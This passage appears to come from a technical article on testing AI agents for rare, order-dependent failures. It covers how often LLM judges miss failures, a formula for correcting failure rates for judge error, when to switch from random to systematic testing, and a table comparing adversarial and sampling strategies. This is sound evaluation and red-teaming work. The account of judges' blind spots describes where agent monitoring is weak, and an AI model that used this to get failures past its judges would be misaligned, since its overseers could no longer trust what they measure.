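Judges also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of multi-turn transactional agents recognized only about 18% to 22% of the failure patterns. If a judge misses four out of five failures at random, finding the three-event failure takes about 1,300 random runs instead of 259. If it always misses that kind of failure, more runs won't help. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing. According to the paper, this puts no limit on the true failure rate unless humans also check some of the conversations.

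Testers can correct a measured rate for known judge errors. If the judge flags a share f of harmless runs and catches a share s of failures, then

true rate = (share of runs flagged − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this type, with a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty about the judge. For rare failures, the correction requires an extremely precise value of f. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows that false alarms, not missed cases, then cause most of the error in the measured rate. If f is around 1% and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, estimating f to within half the true rate would take about four million runs that humans have confirmed as harmless, which is far more work than reading the flagged transcripts.

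### Combining the strategies

A tester can switch strategies partway through the budget. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compare random testing with an ideal systematic method that never tests two equivalent inputs. Random testing progresses quickly at first, then slows because more of its tests repeat what earlier ones have shown. They therefore propose starting with random testing and switching when the systematic method is likely to discover more per unit of time. In their simulations, this approach did about as well as the better of the two methods, or outperformed both.

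The time each test takes also matters. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test to cover 90% of the possible inputs first. An agent's run can take minutes, so planning an array in advance adds almost nothing to the total time. A search that calls a judge after every step and saves the agent's files could more easily become too slow to beat random testing.

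For the office agent, a tester could sensibly begin with random runs of ten different actions, which need no signal and have a good chance of finding failures that depend on two or three events. The tester could then check the runs for changes in files, accounts or messages that might lead to harm, and use those changes as signals for a search. If the tester suspects particular events, a covering array of just those events is small enough to run, with tests repeated to account for varying replies. The table compares the strategies for this kind of failure.

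| Strategy | What it needs | When it wins | How it misses | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A stated distribution of conversations | The failure needs few events, or the tester has no idea where to look | The distribution makes the right order very unlikely | The failure rate in that distribution is probably below a calculable limit |
| Ordering coverage | A list of events and a guess at the depth | A few known events matter and the right order nearly always fails | The list lacks an event, the failure needs a longer order, or it occurs only sometimes | Every listed order passed at least once |
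| Tree search | A way to return to earlier points and a score that rises before the failure | The early steps leave visible traces | The early steps look harmless, or a saved reply rules out the failure | The branches it tried contained no failure that the judge recognized |
| Adaptive adversarial search | Informative replies and a capable tester | Failures resemble each other or follow from what the agent reveals | It keeps varying known failures, or ignores differences in order | This tester found nothing with this budget |
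| Rare-event simulation | A reliable signal, or a known route to the failure with known probabilities | The tester needs the rate of a failure too rare to sample directly | The last step gives no warning, or another route leads to the failure | The rate is probably low along the routes that the method could reach |
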